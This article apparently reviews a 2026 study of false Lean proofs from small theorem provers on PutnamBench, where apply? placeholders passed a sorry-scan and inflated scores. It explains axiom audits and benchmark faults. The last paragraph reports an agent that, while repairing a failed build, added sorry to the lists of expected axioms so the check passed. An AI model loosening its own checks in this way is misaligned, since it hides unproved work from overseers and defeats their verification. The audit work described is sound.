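Vamshi and Yang tested three small provers without training them further: DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (the smaller of DeepSeek's two models), Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B. They used miniF2F, PutnamBench and two physics benchmarks, the college-level LeanPhysBench and the graduate-level PhysLeandata.

Each model attempted the problems in two ways. In whole-proof sampling, it wrote a fixed number of separate proofs. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program built a tree of partial plans, each a list of proof steps in ordinary English, and spent more attempts on the plans that had scored well. In each of four rounds, the program picked one plan and the model proposed four possible next steps. The model then wrote two Lean proofs for each extended plan, or eight with a larger budget, for a total of 32 or 128 attempts per problem.

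The reward for an extended plan was the model's own rating of the new step plus the share of the Lean proofs that passed the check, each between 0 and 1. The check ran on Lean 4.15.0 through the Kimina Lean Server, and a proof passed if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`.

Vamshi and Yang then added `#print axioms` to the end of every accepted proof and recompiled it. They removed a proof from the results if its axiom list included `sorryAx`. If the proof also contained `apply?` or one of the cardinal lemmas from the 2025 case, they deleted that part and confirmed that the rest no longer compiled. By their own account, they are not Lean experts, and they used the 2025 patterns only to identify suspicious code. Because they listed the axioms of every accepted proof, they could also find placeholders that came from tricks nobody had described.

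### Results on PutnamBench

Only the DeepSeek model had accepted proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, and only on PutnamBench. The table gives the number of problems it solved out of 659.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 (31%) |
| Sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 (44%) |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 (41%) |
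| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 (43%) |

The false proofs changed which model looked best. Before the audit, the DeepSeek model with tree search appeared to solve more problems than the Goedel model with tree search, 27 to 26 with 32 attempts and 44 to 36 with 128. The audit reduced the DeepSeek model's counts to 16 and 25, putting it behind the Goedel model, whose counts did not change.

Unaudited counts also overstated the benefit of extra attempts. Going from 32 samples to 128 raised the DeepSeek model's unaudited count by five problems but its audited count by only one.

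Tree search produced more false proofs than sampling, but the share was not clearly higher. With 128 attempts, the shares were almost equal. With 32 attempts, the gap of 31% against 41% could easily be chance, because 4 out of 13 is compatible with a true share from about 13% to 58%. Vamshi and Yang averaged the other benchmarks over five runs but ran PutnamBench only once, so there is no direct measure of how much these counts vary.

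### Could the search have favoured false proofs?

A search that relies on a faulty check can be drawn towards the fault. The program chose the plan with the highest value of this formula:

```
average reward + √2 · √(ln(parent's visits) / own visits)
```

The second term favours plans that the program has rarely tried. After the first round, each of the four plans has one visit, so this term is the same for all of them and the choice depends on the rewards. Suppose the model has given all four steps the same rating, and one of the eight Lean proofs contains a placeholder that the check misses. The plan behind that proof gets an extra 0.5, so the program expands it next, and the model writes more proofs from a plan that has already led it to a placeholder.

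But this effect can't easily explain why tree search falsely solved more problems. The program starts a new tree for each theorem, and a problem counts as solved after one accepted proof, so the problem is already in the total by the time a false proof can attract more attempts. Those extra attempts could produce further false proofs of the same theorem. They could also replace attempts that might have led to a real proof, which would presumably have kept the problem in the audited count.

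A simpler explanation is that different plans led to more varied proofs, both real and false. With 128 attempts, tree search found real proofs for 2.5 times as many problems as sampling did, and false proofs for about 2.4 times as many.

Vamshi and Yang suggest that the search could increase the number of false proofs from a model that already writes them, but they do not attribute the counts to the search. Running the search on PutnamBench with the model's own ratings as the only reward could test this suggestion. They tried that version on miniF2F, where the audit found no false proofs with either reward.

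### A false proof about towers of twos

The paper includes one of the false proofs in full, for problem B5 of the 1997 Putnam competition. The problem is to prove that a tower of n twos and a tower of n − 1 twos leave the same remainder when divided by n. For n = 3, the towers are 2^(2^2) = 16 and 2^2 = 4, and both leave remainder 1.

The model tried induction. It had to get from a statement about remainders on division by k to one about division by k + 1, which is the hard part of this approach. A shortened version of its attempt at that step is:

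```
(try omega) <;>
(try { apply? })
<;> omega
```

`try` runs a tactic and continues even if the tactic fails. `omega` could not prove the step, so Lean went on to `apply?`, which also found no proof but closed the goal with a placeholder. `<;>` applies the next tactic to every remaining goal. None remained, so the last `omega` ran on no goals and could not fail. The rest of the proof uses this step as if the model had proved it.

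For this theorem, `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and `sorryAx`. When Vamshi and Yang deleted the `apply?` branch, the proof stopped compiling.

### Why did the check accept these proofs?

Vamshi and Yang attribute the false proofs to the 2025 `apply?` bug and conclude that it persists in Lean 4.15, but another explanation fits the evidence better.

In the 2025 bug, Lean never added the theorem to the environment, so `#print axioms` reported an unknown constant. Here the command printed a list of axioms, so the theorems were in the environment. The bug also required a stray universe level to trigger the hidden error. The printed proof deals only with natural numbers, uses no cardinals, and contains nothing that would obviously create a stray universe level. Participants in the 2025 forum discussion had traced the bug only up to Lean 4.12.

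*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives a later limit, describing the bug as affecting versions before 4.20.0. That limit may account for the later variant that Thomas Zhu found, which could have affected Lean 4.15. But if that variant's hidden error also kept the theorem out of the environment, the variant could not have produced these axiom lists.

When Lean 4.15 adds a theorem with a placeholder to the environment, it normally warns that the declaration uses `sorry`. Most likely, then, Lean gave the warning and the researchers' check did not use it. Vamshi and Yang describe the check as a scan of the source for the word `sorry`, and such a scan would miss `apply?`.

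Users of the Kimina Lean Server can avoid this mistake. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) reports that the server returns Lean's warnings and errors for each file, and that a function in the accompanying Python package can turn the response into a status. Users can also write their own rule and ignore the warnings. In 2025 the server flagged one of DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs.

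This explanation is an inference, because the paper includes neither the scan's code nor Lean's messages for the false proofs. Anyone could test it by compiling the tower proof in Lean 4.15 and looking for the warning.

If the inference is right, the counts measure how often the model left a placeholder in a proof that otherwise compiled, and provide little information about the 2025 bug. A program that read Lean's warnings would have rejected these proofs without needing to list any axioms. A source scan would also have caught the tower proof if `apply?` had been on its list of forbidden words. *LeanTree* (2025) describes a proof-search tool that bans the tactic by default for this reason.

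It would also bear on what DeepSeek's training taught the model. DeepSeek's warning check would probably have rejected the tower proof and given it no reward. Training may have rewarded proofs that used `apply?` with cardinals and so made the tactic more common in general, or the model may write `apply?` when it is stuck. The proofs in DeepSeek's appendix came from the mode without reasoning, but Vamshi and Yang's prompt allowed the model to reason before writing the proof, so the habit may not be limited to that mode.

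### What the audit could miss

Vamshi and Yang removed a proof only if it depended on `sorryAx`. A proof that relied on a declared axiom or on `native_decide` would have stayed in the results, although `#print axioms` would have listed the extra axiom. They also don't explain how they treated a theorem for which `#print axioms` gave an error, and the original 2025 bug would have shown up as such an error.

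The audit did not cover the theorem statements. The prompt let the model begin its answer with the theorem declaration, so the model could have changed the statement. The paper does not describe any check of the statements against the originals.

Even an unchanged statement can be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and found 398 faults that Lean could confirm, including false theorems, contradictory hypotheses and unsound axioms. Some problems appear in several versions, so 398 out of 10,000 is not a reliable error rate.

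Differences in library versions also make the totals hard to compare with published scores. Vamshi and Yang cite an earlier experiment in which the largest Goedel model solved 86 PutnamBench problems with an older version of Mathlib and 75 with a newer one.

### Other measured rates

Few other audits report both the number of false proofs and the number checked. The table lists those audits alongside the new results. The first two rows count problems, and the rest count proofs.

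| What the researchers checked | Relied on a placeholder or invented axiom | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Small DeepSeek model on PutnamBench, 128 samples | 8 of 18 | 44% |
| Small DeepSeek model on PutnamBench, tree search with 128 attempts | 19 of 44 | 43% |
| Large DeepSeek model on PutnamBench | 0 of 49 | 0% |
| DeepSeek's released miniF2F proofs | 1 of 439 | 0.2% |
| Early CryptoProver on a cryptographic library | 11 of about 1,178 | 0.9% |
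| Reference proofs in the dataset NuminaMath-LEAN | 26 of 9,448 | 0.3% |

The last row comes from Dos Santos and colleagues, who needed valid proofs to measure the speed of their server. They selected the proofs that the dataset marked as complete and found that 26 contained `sorry` and 3 did not compile. These results show that proofs labelled "complete" still need to be checked, but they do not show how often a prover writes placeholders, because the proofs are the dataset's reference solutions.

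Some published rechecks can't go in the table. *ProofEvolve* (2026) reports that 20,554 proofs released with the first Goedel-Prover passed a check that allowed only the three standard axioms. The check also rejected proofs that took more than five minutes or used `native_decide`, and the paper does not count these separately from proofs with placeholders.

The rates differ partly because DeepSeek's released proofs had already passed its warning check, whereas the scan in the August 2026 study probably let through any `apply?` proof that compiled.

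The share of solutions that are false also depends on the benchmark's difficulty. With 128 samples, the small DeepSeek model correctly solved only 10 of the 659 PutnamBench problems, so 8 false solutions made up a large share. On miniF2F, where the same model solved more than three quarters of the 244 test problems, 8 false solutions would have been about 4% of its solutions.

The 8 falsely solved problems came from 84,352 attempts, a rate of at least one false proof per 10,500 attempts or so. At that rate, the five miniF2F runs with 256 samples per problem would have produced about 30 false proofs, but the audit found none. The model must have written acceptable-looking placeholders less often on miniF2F, perhaps because it got stuck less on easier problems.

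A project can also audit its axioms continuously. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large Lean project, written by agents, about a result in the theory of computation. After an automated tracker found that one contribution depended on `sorryAx` through other results, the team reverted it, made the unproved result an explicit premise, and added a program that lists the axioms of important theorems during every build. The build fails if a list differs from the expected one.

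Later, an agent repairing a failed build added `sorry` to two of the lists of expected axioms to make the check pass. This was possible only because the agent could edit the file containing those lists. An audit found the change after fourteen minutes, and the team restored the lists and proved the missing lemma. They recorded no other case of an agent loosening the check.
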